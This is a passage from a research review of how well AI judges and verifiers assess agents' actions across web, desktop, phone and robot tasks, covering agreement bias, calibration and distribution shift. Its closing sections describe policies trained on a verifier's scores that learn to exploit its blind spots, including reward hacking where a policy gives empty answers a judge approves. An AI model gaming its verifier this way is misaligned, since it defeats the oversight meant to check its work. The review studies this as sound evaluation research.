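| Fixed rules | 22% | 71% |

General models can therefore recognise many household mistakes without being trained to do so. But these judges saw the whole sequence, including what happened after each action, and did not have to interpret camera images. They found clear contradictions, such as switching off a microwave that was never on, but tended not to flag objects being picked up long before they were needed. One judge wrongly flagged setting a second plate on a table as a pointless repeat of setting the first.

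*RoboVerify* (Liu, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that prompting can work. In this study, a language model takes over after a robot policy has failed, for example by dropping a shoe beside its box. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash proposes five actions, and the same model, with no extra training, picks one. Across 520 failures in three simulators, this raised the recovery rate from 19.8% to 46.0%. OpenAI's much more expensive GPT-6 Astra reached 51.4% with one proposal per decision.

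The judge receives the proposed actions and the measurements behind them but not the policy's reasoning, so a persuasive explanation can't influence it. A program also gives it a table of geometric facts, such as the distance from the gripper's target to the nearest measured points. Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the method on 120 of the failures:

| How the agent chose its action | Recovered |
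|---|---|
| One proposal, no choice | 17.5% |
| Random choice among five | 20.0% |
| Prompted judge without the geometric table | 32.5% |
| Prompted judge with the table | 44.2% |

Even without the table, the judge beat a random choice by 12.5 points, or 15 recoveries. Some of this gain may come from memory rather than better ranking, because the judge also notes the current subgoal and carries that note forward. Still, an untrained model clearly improved on its own single proposals, which the small Qwen judge in VeGAS did not do.

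However, a powerful judge is not enough by itself. Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (*Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026) had GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra choose between two short robot movements in four simulated tabletop tasks. Neither beat a verifier with fewer than a million parameters, which reached a success rate of 82.3%, compared with 78.8% for the policy alone and 77.5% for random choice. GPT-6 Astra also increased the typical decision time from 0.7 to 7.4 seconds.

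The team trained a separate copy of the small verifier for each test task on 80 of the policy's own runs, an advantage it wouldn't have on unfamiliar tasks. The GPT models received the camera images and robot commands, but no table like Liu and colleagues' to relate the movements to the objects. They also chose between only two candidates, which limits how much any judge can help.

A general model can guide a robot's choice of movement without judging every action. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026), the model marks a path on the first camera image, and a simple program picks the movement that stays closest to it. This method raised success by an average of 12.6% in simulation and 35% on real robots, and it beat a trained value model. But the path stays fixed for the whole task, so it can become wrong if the scene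 changes.

Results on household robot tasks are weaker. *EVE* (Ali, Patlin and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5-VL-72B verifiers, with no additional training, to adjust a policy's movements when a program detected erratic behaviour. On tabletop tasks, success rose from 67.1% to 72.2%, compared with 68.1% for a verifier trained on 20 million synthetic comparisons. On six household tasks, such as opening a fridge or picking up groceries, the change in success ranged from a 0.4-point drop to a 2.2-point gain. With 1,008 runs per task, even the largest gain could be due to chance.

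Ali and colleagues also compared judges of different sizes on one household task, where the 72B model did better than the 7B and 32B versions. But on the tabletop tasks, a newer 8B model scored 70.7%, close to the 72B model's score, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to a judge's quality. The verifiers both select among proposals and influence the movement. When their suggestion completely replaced the policy's movement, success dropped sharply.

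*Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to VeGAS, in which a lightly trained model scores a household agent's proposed actions before execution. In its tests, performance improved only when the agent also learned from the results of its actions, with updates to both the policy and the scoring model during the task.

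## Why do prompted judges fail when the inputs change?

Singhi and colleagues tested small prompted judges on household tasks and found no gain. Fan and colleagues found that a Qwen3-VL-8B judge helped their policies on screen tasks but made most policies worse at robot pointing. None of these judges had been trained to score actions, so it isn't obvious what was unfamiliar about the new inputs.

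An input can be familiar to a prompted judge because it resembles either the model's general training data or the cases someone used to choose the judge's question, worked examples and threshold. It can be familiar in one way but not the other. For example, a model may have processed thousands of hotel pages in training but have a threshold that suits only phone settings menus.

People keep the prompt that did best on the tuning cases, whatever the reason. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, show how misleading such cases can be. They took model-written proofs with human labels and applied a crude rule that called a proof right only if the problem didn't contain the word "triangle" and the text contained a row of three dashes. The rule was 65% accurate, better than GPT-4.1. It worked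 because models often got geometry wrong, and the ones that wrote more of the correct proofs used dashes between sections. A prompt chosen on such data could do well because of the habits of a few proof writers, then do worse when another model writes the proofs.

### Five kinds of change

| What changes | Example on the booking page |
|---|---|
| Screens or tasks | The agent books a ferry on a Portuguese site instead of a hotel on an English one |
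| The policy | A better agent no longer taps blank space, but sometimes taps the 12 under the wrong month |
| The action format | The judge receives "click element 47" instead of a circle on the screenshot |
| The standard of success | The user wants the cheapest room, and a lucky guess no longer counts |
| The prompt | "Is this tap correct?" becomes "Should the agent execute this tap?" |

Several things usually change at once. Moving from phone screens to a simulated kitchen brings new scenes, a different policy, commands instead of taps and a different test of success, so the household judges' failure can't be attributed to any one of these changes. Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. Some vary only the policy, the format or the prompt, but most of them use finished runs or text.

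### When scores rise, does the ranking survive?

A change of inputs can make a judge less accurate by shifting all its scores or by narrowing the gap between its scores for right and wrong actions. Suppose that on familiar pages, scores average 0.60 for right actions and 0.40 for wrong ones. Each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the judge accepts any action that scores above 0.50. On one unfamiliar site, every score rises by 0.10. On another, only the scores for wrong actions rise by that amount.

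| Pages | Threshold | Right actions accepted | Wrong actions accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.50 | 84% | 16% | 0.92 |
| All scores 0.10 higher | 0.50 | 98% | 50% | 0.92 |
| All scores 0.10 higher | 0.60 | 84% | 16% | 0.92 |
| Only wrong actions 0.10 higher | 0.50 | 84% | 50% | 0.76 |
| Only wrong actions 0.10 higher | 0.55 | 69% | 31% | 0.76 |

When all scores rise together, their ranking stays the same, so best-of-N makes the same choices as before. An override rule with a fixed threshold does worse because it keeps more wrong greedy actions, which now score above the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.60 fully restores the rule's performance, and a modest number of labelled steps from the new site would be enough to find roughly the right value.

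When only the wrong actions' scores rise, no threshold restores the old performance, and best-of-N gets worse too. Given one right and one wrong candidate with independent scores, the judge now scores the wrong one higher 24% of the time, up from 8%. Yet the judge accepts 50% of wrong actions on both unfamiliar sites. A rise in false approvals is therefore a sign that something has changed, but a developer can't tell from it whether moving the threshold will help.

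### Agreement bias

Andrade and colleagues (ICLR 2026) conducted the most thorough study of false approvals. They used general-purpose models to judge about 1,300 finished runs from the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena (shopping, classified advertisements and a forum) and the 369 desktop tasks of OSWorld. The judge received all the screenshots and actions from a run, but no text written by the agent. It answered "success", "partial success" or "failure", and partial successes counted as failures. The correct verdicts came from programs that check the final state.

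Every model accepted most of the successful runs, between 80% and 96%, but caught failures less reliably. Andrade and colleagues call this agreement bias and put failure detection "as low as 50%", but in their own results Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite caught only 34% of failed runs and GPT-4.1 Mini 40%. GPT-5 did best, with 78%. Andrade and colleagues count more than 13 model families, but their main results cover 12 models from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta. These models are all old now, and newer judges may well catch more failures, although GPT-5.6 Sol's reluctance to call a subgoal infeasible on OSWorld-Pro suggests that the bias persists.

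In one failed run, the agent had to buy the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on its packaging. It searched, put the first result in the cart and stopped, without comparing prices or paying. The judge wrote that the agent had added the cheapest such deodorant and completed all the necessary steps. In a more extreme case, the agent answered a question about an item's location without opening the item's page. The answer happened to be correct, but nothing in the run supported it. The judge still approved the run, citing a page the agent had never visited.

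The team tried 28 answer formats, including verbal scales, numbers, true-or-false statements and multiple choice, and also reworded and reordered the criteria. The judges' answers stayed near the top whatever the scale. When a model rated its confidence in success from 1 to 10, about three-quarters of its ratings fell in the top tenth of the scale, although only 47% of the runs had succeeded. Models seldom chose "uncertain" when the prompt offered it. A choice between only success and failure worked worse than the three-way scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 47% of the failures on VisualWebArena with the three-way scale but 36% with the two-way choice, probably because it could no longer label half-finished runs "partial success".

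Majority voting didn't help either. Taking the most common of eight verdicts changed failure detection from 47% to 48% on VisualWebArena and from 63% to 62% on OSWorld. Voting amplifies whichever answer the model gives more often, and a single sampled verdict on a failed VisualWebArena run was right only 48% of the time on average. If each verdict on a run has a 40% chance of being right and the verdicts are independent, a majority vote of nine is right only 27% of the time. Extended reasoning, which also uses more computation, did improve detection, to 55% on VisualWebArena and 73% on OSWorld, but it still missed many failures.

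These results all concern judgments of whole runs. A judge of a single tap has less evidence but may also have less to overlook, so its bias could be larger or smaller. The bias harms best-of-N selection when the judge overrates wrong candidates more than right ones, or gives so many candidates the top score that it can't separate them. Overrating every candidate equally has no effect on selection as long as the scores still differ.

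### Stronger agents are harder to judge

Andrade and colleagues found agreement bias on every kind of run they tested, so a change in inputs doesn't cause it. But its size varies with the agent. In their clearest test of a change of policy, they kept the VisualWebArena tasks the same and changed the model behind the agent.

| Judge | Agent's model | Agent's success rate | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs caught |
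|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | 31% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33% | 84% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 90% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | 31% | 85% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 93% | 28% |

Both judges approved more of the stronger agent's runs, whether or not the runs had succeeded. The weaker judge caught only 28% of the stronger agent's failures. A gap in capability explains these results better than Gemini 2.5 Flash favouring its own work, because Gemini 2.0 Flash was also more lenient with the Gemini 2.5 agent than with GPT-4o, and neither judge was given the agent's writing.

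Some of this is a threshold problem, because a stricter cut-off would reject some of the extra false approvals. The judge may also have become worse at ranking successful runs above failed ones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash went from judging Gemini 2.0's runs to judging those of its own model, its acceptance rate rose by 6 percentage points for successful runs and 16 for failed ones. Worse ranking could explain this pattern, but so could a looser threshold on the same ROC curve, so the table isn't enough to tell whether ranking got worse.

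Judges probably look good on weak agents because those agents' failures are obvious. On OSWorld, three judges caught an average of 41% of the failures in runs of up to ten steps, but 89% in runs of more than 30. An agent that is still running after 30 steps has often strayed visibly from the task, for example by repeatedly opening irrelevant applications. A developer who tests a judge on such runs could conclude that it is reliable, then upgrade the agent and find that the judge misses about half of the failures.

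### Recalibration helps only when the ranking is good

Andrade and colleagues also tested whether the problem was just a badly placed threshold. They asked the judge for a confidence score from 1 to 10, then used 605 labelled VisualWebArena runs to fit an S-shaped curve that converts the score to a probability (Platt scaling) and to choose the best cut-off. On the remaining third of the tasks, failure detection rose only from 37% to 40%.

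The AUC was 0.65 both before and after Platt scaling, which keeps scores in the same order and so could not have changed it. A cut-off also can't separate the many runs that share the top score. The judge therefore ranked runs poorly, as well as having a lenient threshold. This AUC pools runs from different tasks, and there is no AUC on familiar inputs to compare it with, so it doesn't show that new inputs made the ranking worse.

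Recalibration worked better with finer scores. The team collected eight verdicts per run and calibrated the share that were "success". The judge then caught 68% of failures, up from 41% with a single verdict, but accepted 77% of successful runs, down from 92%. This method required labelled runs from the same distribution, which a developer facing unfamiliar inputs doesn't have. With a cut-off of 0.5 instead of the tuned one, the calibrated judge caught 57% of failures.

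### Self-grounded verification

The paper's remedy, self-grounded verification, splits the judgement into two calls. In the first, the model receives the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how people usually do such a task. In the second, it receives that description and the run, and gives a verdict. In the deodorant example, the description included sorting the results by price and checking out. With that text in the prompt, the same kind of judge detected that the agent had not compared prices, and it did not rate the run a success.

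| Judge | Successful runs accepted, before → after | Failed runs caught, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% → 90% | 34% → 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% → 92% | 40% → 65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% → 89% | 44% → 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 88% | 55% → 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% → 87% | 64% → 78% |
| GPT-5 | 86% → 85% | 78% → 87% |

Overall accuracy rose by 4 to 14 points, depending on the model. Part of the change came from stricter judging, since every judge in the table also rejected more successful runs. But the ranking of runs also improved in the test with confidence ratings, where the AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.74. A stricter threshold alone could not have raised the AUC.

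The description and the verdict need to come from separate calls. When one prompt asked for both, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 49% of failures on VisualWebArena, hardly more than the ordinary judge's 47%. Two calls with nearly the same wording caught 67%, and a first prompt written for the purpose raised that to 71%. Andrade and colleagues explain that a model with the run already in its input tends to write a description that fits the run. Which model wrote the description mattered much less. The judge caught 69% of failures with a weaker model's description and 76% with a combination of descriptions from three model families.

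The better verdicts also helped agents finish more tasks. On VisualWebArena, the judge reviewed the work whenever the agent reported that it was done, and sent written feedback if it disagreed. An ordinary judge raised success from 45% to 46%, while self-grounded verification raised it to 54% and used 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone. On OSWorld, with a check every five steps, success was 22% without a judge, 24% with an ordinary judge and 27% with self-grounded verification. A robot policy that had to hang a tool on a hook succeeded in 24% of attempts without a judge, 16% with an ordinary judge and 32% with self-grounded verification, but these are only 12, 8 and 16 successes out of 50 attempts each.

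None of these tests had the judge choose among candidate actions. A step verifier could write its description before receiving any candidates. On the booking page, an outline such as "set the dates, then search" might well help it reject tap A, the premature search, but it would not help it tell the 12 under June from the 12 under May.

The method also doesn't fix perceptual errors. In one run, both the agent and the judge miscounted the objects in an image. In another, the judge noticed that the agent had stopped too early, but not that it had miscounted the red keys and written its comment in the wrong place. To catch the misplaced comment, the judge would have needed to know which small button the agent had clicked.

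### When the standard of success changes

The stricter judge rejected some successful runs because it applied a different standard of success from the benchmark's. One task was to buy the least expensive canvas print with grapes from a shop's "Posters & Prints" category. The agent searched, bought the first result and happened to get the right print. VisualWebArena's checking program passed the run because the final order was correct. The self-grounded judge failed it because nothing in the run showed that the print was the cheapest. Neither verdict is unreasonable, but a judge tuned to one standard will look inaccurate when measured against the other.

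The programs also had faults. Some task instructions were only to find an item, but the program also required the agent to finish on the item's page. Andrade and colleagues added the missing requirement to those instructions and corrected other errors. On a separate set of web runs labeled by people, the original programs accepted 58% of the runs labeled successful, and the revised programs accepted 92%. A judge's measured accuracy could therefore change considerably between the two versions of the programs even if its scores stayed the same.

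A strict standard can also cause an agent to fail during a run. When a request allowed either Ohio or Pennsylvania, the judge required the cheapest option across both states. The agent, which had already given an acceptable answer, went back to compare and ran out of steps. The judge wrongly rejected the agent's work on 7.4% of VisualWebArena tasks, but this turned success into failure on only 0.8% of tasks.

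### The same run in a different form

A judge may also receive the same actions in another form. Some systems merge several operations into one named action, hand part of the work to a second agent, or shorten old history to save space. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) applied these three changes to recorded runs of text-based, tool-using agents, while keeping the underlying run, the task, the judge's instructions and the correct verdict the same.

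Across seven models and four judging procedures, judges that had been correct on the original record gave a wrong verdict or none 31% of the time when operations were merged, 31% when a second agent's work was hidden, and 20% when the history was shortened. For a judge that simply answers, as most step verifiers do, the figures were 16%, 17% and 14%, and nearly all of its failures on merged operations were wrong verdicts. Judges that had to cite evidence before answering gave no verdict more often, which is safer for an evaluator but of little use to an agent that has to act.

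In part of the study, the judge assessed one designated step on AgentProcessBench. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 18%, 18% and 12% of its correct verdicts when it answered directly.

These changes remove information as well as altering the format. When Sheshanarayana and Goli restored the missing details, judges recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. In a smaller test with two models, repeating the question with the same reduced record recovered between 23% and 33% of them, so some of the losses are ordinary variation between calls. The headline figure therefore overstates the evidence that a new format alone harms a judge. Fan and colleagues' red-circle test isolates the effect of format better, because coordinates and a circle specify the same tap. Jev still chose significantly worse with the coordinates than with the circle.

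### A reworded prompt

Mahdavi and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3-30B as a judge of mathematics, using three prompts from earlier work. One is a general request to assess a solution, and the other two are specific to proofs. The model judged 204 competition proofs, few of them correct, and then a set of solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of those solutions had the right answer. Each verdict was the majority of five judgments.

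| Prompt | Proofs: precision | Proofs: recall | Numerical answers: precision | Numerical answers: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18% | 100% | 58% | 75% |
| Proof prompt from the Open Proof Corpus | 23% | 100% | 60% | 67% |
| Proof prompt from a Gemini-based agent | 58% | 87% | 65% | 16% |

With the general prompt, the judge accepted nearly every proof. With the Gemini-based prompt, it accepted about 86% fewer wrong proofs but rejected 13% of the right ones. Anyone tuning on this set alone would choose the Gemini-based prompt.

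On the numerical problems, the same prompt rejected 84% of the solutions with the right answer. That set is balanced, so the table implies false positive rates of 54% with the general prompt and 8% with the Gemini-based one. The judge was far stricter with the Gemini-based prompt, but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Some of the rejected solutions may have reached the right number by faulty reasoning, which a proof prompt is supposed to catch, so the 16% acceptance rate may partly reflect a change of standard. The result still shows that a prompt that suits one set of inputs can fail on another. Training the model on labelled proofs removed most of the difference between the two proof prompts.

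There is less evidence for agents that work on screens. At a fixed cut-off, Jev's accuracy differed by more than 13 points between two questions that meant almost the same thing. One of the variations Andrade and colleagues tried used criteria that an earlier team had written for web tasks. On VisualWebArena, these criteria raised failure detection from 47% to 53% but lowered the share of successful runs accepted from 90% to 83%, so they mostly made the judge stricter.

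### How good is the evidence for other causes?

The best-supported remaining explanation is that candidates from one policy are all plausible. They come from the same model and the same screen, so a misunderstanding that affects one often affects several. Fan and colleagues show a phone screen on which every selector except Bel tapped the words of a review instead of its "See more" link, an action that looks sensible when described in text. The drop in failure detection with stronger agents and shorter runs fits this explanation, but both results come from finished runs, and neither experiment varied only the plausibility of the mistakes. Prompted judges can still help despite plausible errors, since they improved all three policies on average in Fan and colleagues' main screen tests.

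In simulators, prompted judges likely fail in part because they don't know the simulator's rules, but the evidence is mostly examples. In one of Singhi and colleagues' household tasks, the agent had to take a book to "the large comfortable lounging spot" and proposed looking for an armchair. The trained verifier rejected this because the simulator's name for the intended object was "Sofa". Another example is a mistake that o3 invented to train the verifier. An agent tries to pick up a tennis racket without first using the "find" command, and o3 marked the action wrong because the agent had not yet located the racket. A judge without the simulator's names and rules could miss either mistake. A direct test would be to give an untrained judge these rules and measure its choices again. The closest existing evidence is from RoboVerify, where a geometric table helped an untrained judge, but the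 table supplied measurements instead of rules.

On ordinary websites, missing knowledge seems to matter less. Failure detection by Andrade and colleagues' judge was 47% without a web search tool and 44% with one, but it rose to 71% when the model first wrote down its own knowledge. The model already had much of the knowledge it needed but did not apply it.

For small visual details, the evidence is mixed. ScreenSpot-Pro tests clicks on high-resolution screenshots of professional software, and the older ScreenSpot uses more ordinary screens. The Qwen3-VL-8B judge added less on ScreenSpot-Pro with all three of Fan and colleagues' policies:

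| Policy | Judge's gain on ScreenSpot | Judge's gain on ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-3B | 2.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GUI-R1-7B | 1.3 points | 0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.1 points | −0.7 points |

Small targets could explain this, but so could unfamiliar software. A shortage of correct candidates could also explain it, since the policies' greedy clicks were right far less often on ScreenSpot-Pro. In the household tests, small visual details are an unlikely cause, because the trained verifier did almost as well without any image.

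An agent's account of its work can also sway a judge, so the critic's prompt in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* requires the critic to check the agent's stated rule against the task.

The most speculative explanation concerns how developers train general models. Andrade and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings teaches models to satisfy people even when that makes them less accurate, and that models can fail to retrieve what they know when a prompt presents the information in an unhelpful way. The two-call method's success fits the retrieval explanation. But the team changed only prompts and sampling, so they can't trace agreement bias to any stage of training.

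## Do trained verifiers hold up better as agents and tasks change?

Training could correct several faults that make prompted judges unreliable. A model fine-tuned on labelled steps gets practice in rejecting plausible but wrong taps, and it can learn facts about an app or simulator that its general training didn't cover. But a prompted general model may cope better with change because it has no narrow training set for new inputs to depart from. In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that trained critics need expensive data and generalise poorly to unfamiliar environments. However, their benchmark compares only prompted judges, whose accuracy also varied between environments. With one prompting method, Qwen3-VL-235B judged 76.5% of finished runs correctly on Linux desktops and 84.7% on websites.

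A fair test would prompt one copy of a model, train another, and have both judge the same familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The result would favour training if the trained copy is still more accurate on the unfamiliar inputs, even by a smaller margin, and prompting if the prompted copy overtakes it. A drop in the trained copy's accuracy alone wouldn't show that prompting is better, because the unfamiliar inputs may be harder for both copies.

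Few experiments with agents meet this standard. V-Droid still outperformed other agents on unseen apps, and the VeGAS verifier helped three policies that were new to it, but neither test compared the verifier with a prompted copy of the same model. Fan and colleagues got mixed results with trained critics on web pages, and the critics used different base models from the prompted judges.

### One judge, with and without training

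In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) come closest to the fair test for screen agents. Their judge is an outcome verifier that can call a second model to inspect the live application when the screenshots are inconclusive, for example by opening a settings page. They trained the judge only on runs from OSWorld's Linux desktops, then tested it on phones and websites without further training. The prompted and trained judges used the same instructions and second model. The table shows how often each judge, before and after training, agreed with a program that checked the outcome.

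| Base model | Linux desktop | Phone | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73.7% → 82.0% | 73.5% → 77.5% | 61.5% → 62.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 66.5% → 77.8% | 65.0% → 72.5% | 55.0% → 62.0% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.6 (1B) | 52.3% → 77.1% | 58.8% → 75.5% | 40.5% → 62.3% |

Training didn't make any of the judges worse on an unfamiliar platform, but the 4B judge's gain shrank from 8.3 points on desktops to 4.0 on phones and 1.3 on websites. The phone and web tests had only 100 runs each, so both smaller gains could be due to chance. The 1B judge improved a lot on every platform, but part of its gain may come from answering "uncertain" less often, since that counted as wrong.

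OpenAI's GPT-5.4, prompted in the same way, matched the trained 4B judge on desktops at 81.9% but reached only 64.0% on phones and 58.5% on websites. Even the prompted 4B model beat GPT-5.4 on phones and websites, so a larger general model isn't always the better judge.

The desktop gains may be somewhat inflated. Wang and colleagues kept the training and test runs separate, but both came from OSWorld, so the judge may have trained on other runs of the test tasks.

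### The shelf life of a fine-tuned judge

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a text-only experiment to measure how much that kind of familiarity can matter. It varied the questions separately from the models that wrote the answers. Each judge received a question and two answers by the same model, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one. A judge got credit only if it picked the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

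Most of the questions were olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. Singh and colleagues sorted the models that answered them into a weak, mostly older group that solved 17–26% of the problems and a strong, mostly newer group that solved 42–50%. They trained judges on 70,000 pairs of answers from one group or the other. Both training sets covered the same questions, so differences between the judges come from the answers.

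They used three base models and three training methods. A judge learned to imitate correct judgements written by GPT-4o, to prefer GPT-4o's correct judgements to its incorrect ones, or to do both. These are the results for the combined method on questions absent from training:

| Base model | Answers used in training | Accuracy on weak models' answers | Accuracy on strong models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
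| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| | Weak | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| | Strong | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | None | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| | Weak | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| | Strong | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 24B | None | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| | Weak | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| | Strong | 68.5% | 71.1% |

All nine judges trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers, by an average of 3.6 points (range 0.9 to 6.2). Singh and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned judges aren't future-proof, but the untrained base models lost almost as much, 3.5 points on average. Strong models' answers were evidently harder to judge even for models that hadn't been fine-tuned on weak models' answers. Every trained judge still beat its untrained base model on strong answers, by 6 to 28 points.

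Judges trained on strong answers had less trouble with the reverse change, scoring an average of 1.6 points lower on weak answers than on strong ones. The weak answers were unfamiliar to these judges but easier to judge, which partly offset the unfamiliarity. For judges trained on weak answers, strong answers are both unfamiliar and harder to judge.

Retraining on strong answers raised accuracy on them in all nine cases, by 4.1 points on average, and lowered accuracy on weak answers by 1.1 points. Singh and colleagues also tried an update that needs less compute, in which they gave the judges trained to prefer correct judgements a little more training on strong answers. This changed accuracy on strong answers by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points for the three base models, compared with 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points for training on strong answers from the start.

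The trained judges scored 4.9 points lower on average on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training, while the untrained models' scores hardly changed. The drop comes from training, but it may largely be the loss of an advantage the judges had on familiar questions, whose answers they may have learned. The largest drop was from 81.3% to 71.1%, and that judge still scored 33 points higher than its untrained base model. The new questions came from the same collection as the old ones, so the test doesn't show how the judges would do on other kinds of questions.

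On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend more on knowledge, the drop from weak to strong answers was only 0.1 to 1.8 points. The effect of a better answering model therefore varies with the subject, so the mathematics figures can't serve as estimates of the drop for taps on a screen.

The experiment resembles step selection in one way, because the judge had to rank a right and a wrong candidate from the same source. But the judge could read a complete solution, whereas a step verifier has to predict what a tap will do. Training may also have helped partly by teaching the judge to ignore the order of the answers, which wouldn't help a verifier that scores each action alone. The experiment's lesson about testing applies better to agents. A verifier tested on new runs of its training tasks may look better than it will on new tasks, and only comparison with an untrained copy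 can show whether a drop in performance with a new policy comes from unfamiliar actions or ones that are harder to judge.

### Judging another model's answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined judges, which are specialised text-only models that decide whether a model's answer complies with a harmful request. People labelled 6,642 answers from four models. The main comparison used equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

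On undisguised requests, the HarmBench classifier, one of the judges, was 45% accurate on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate on answers from a 27B Gemma model. Across all judges, answers from smaller models were slightly harder to assess, the opposite of the pattern in mathematics. A change of policy can therefore make verification easier or harder, and the new policy's general ability doesn't reliably predict which. Accuracy also varied between categories of content, such as cybercrime, harassment and misinformation.

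These accuracies are lower than the judges would achieve on ordinary answers, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That removed most of the obvious refusals. The 13-point gap is also imprecise, since each combination of model and type of request had only about 137 answers on average.

### When the judge itself changes

Someone can replace a verifier without changing its inputs. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) kept the candidate answers fixed in four text datasets and changed only the judge, comparing four sizes of the open model Qwen3 and four successive releases of the commercial model MiniMax M2.

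| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, pairs designed to mislead judges | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, human preferences | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| PandaLM, general instructions | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict, technical answers | 59.5% | 53.0% |

The largest Qwen3 judge was better than the smallest on two datasets and no better on the others. Yang and colleagues ran 18 tests of upgrades from one size or release to the next. After correcting for the number of tests, only two gains remained significant, both from replacing the 1.7B model with the 4B one. On the datasets of paired answers, consecutive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points.

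Two judges with similar accuracy may need different thresholds. Yang and colleagues didn't test thresholds, but in Fan and colleagues' tuning, 0.8 worked best for Jev and 0.10 for GUI-Critic-R1. If a developer replaced GUI-Critic-R1 with Jev and kept the threshold at 0.10, the agent would execute every greedy action that Jev scored between 0.10 and 0.8 without considering alternatives.

Developers don't always control when a prompted judge changes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded proprietary models from its tests partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice. A team that trains its own verifier controls when the weights change, but retraining it to keep up with a better policy also changes its scores, so the team has to tune the threshold again.

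### When the policy learns from the verifier's scores

Unlike the changes described so far, those caused by training the policy on the verifier's scores depend on the verifier's mistakes. The verifier may have learned from an earlier policy that almost never took a particular wrong action, so it has had little training in rejecting that action. If it approves the action, training makes the policy take it more often.

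An invented example shows how this can happen with a verifier that starts out well. On one page, the policy chooses a right tap 60% of the time, an ordinary wrong tap 38% and one particular wrong tap 2%. The verifier approves 90% of the right taps and 10% of the ordinary wrong ones, but always approves the particular wrong tap. Suppose each round of training multiplies the probability of each kind of tap by its approval rate, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

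| Rounds of training | Right taps | Overrated wrong tap | Taps the verifier approves | Wrong taps it approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 2% | 60% | 15% |
| 1 | 90% | 3% | 85% | 41% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% | 90% | 98% |
| 20 | 78% | 22% | 92% | 100% |
| 40 | 31% | 69% | 97% | 100% |

The verifier's false positive rate rises from 15% to 100% even though the verifier doesn't change, because training removes every mistake except the one it can't catch. The policy improves at first, but then the share of right taps falls while the approval rate keeps rising, so a team that tracked only the verifier's scores would see no sign of a problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses this pattern mathematically and reproduces it in a language model.

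As an agent changes, a verifier has to judge different screens as well as different actions. *GUI-Libra* (2026) points out that small step errors compound and alter which screens an agent visits. For example, a policy that has learned to tap "Search" too early will reach more results pages with the wrong dates, and such pages may have been rare in the verifier's training data.

### How often does this happen?

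In text-only training, the results differ widely. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, using a judge to decide which criteria each answer met. A panel of stronger judges then checked the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the scores it gave rose sharply during training, but the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. Models exploited the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B less, but the panel still rejected some of the newly credited criteria throughout training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes a more extreme case in which the policy learned to give empty answers that the judge approved, and training collapsed in five of ten runs.

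*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) provides a counterexample. Stricter tests rejected about 19% of the patches that had passed the original tests, and this share stayed about the same throughout training. However, the verifier was a fixed set of tests, not a model. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) may help explain the difference. In its experiments, exploitation of a verifier's errors increased when the same error worked on many prompts, though whether exploitation grew or faded overall depended on the size of the training steps. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. This suggests that a verifier that always accepts an agent's premature claim to be done is riskier than one that misreads a few unusual icons.

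Few measurements show how a verifier's errors change while a screen agent is being trained. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent trained partly on model-based rewards, and manual inspection found no substantial exploitation of those rewards. When UI-TARS-2 was itself used as a judge, it had an F1 of 83.8% on 300 human-labelled runs, but that single figure can't show whether false approvals became more common as the agent changed. The report argues that a wrongly approved run still contains many correct steps, which also receive credit.

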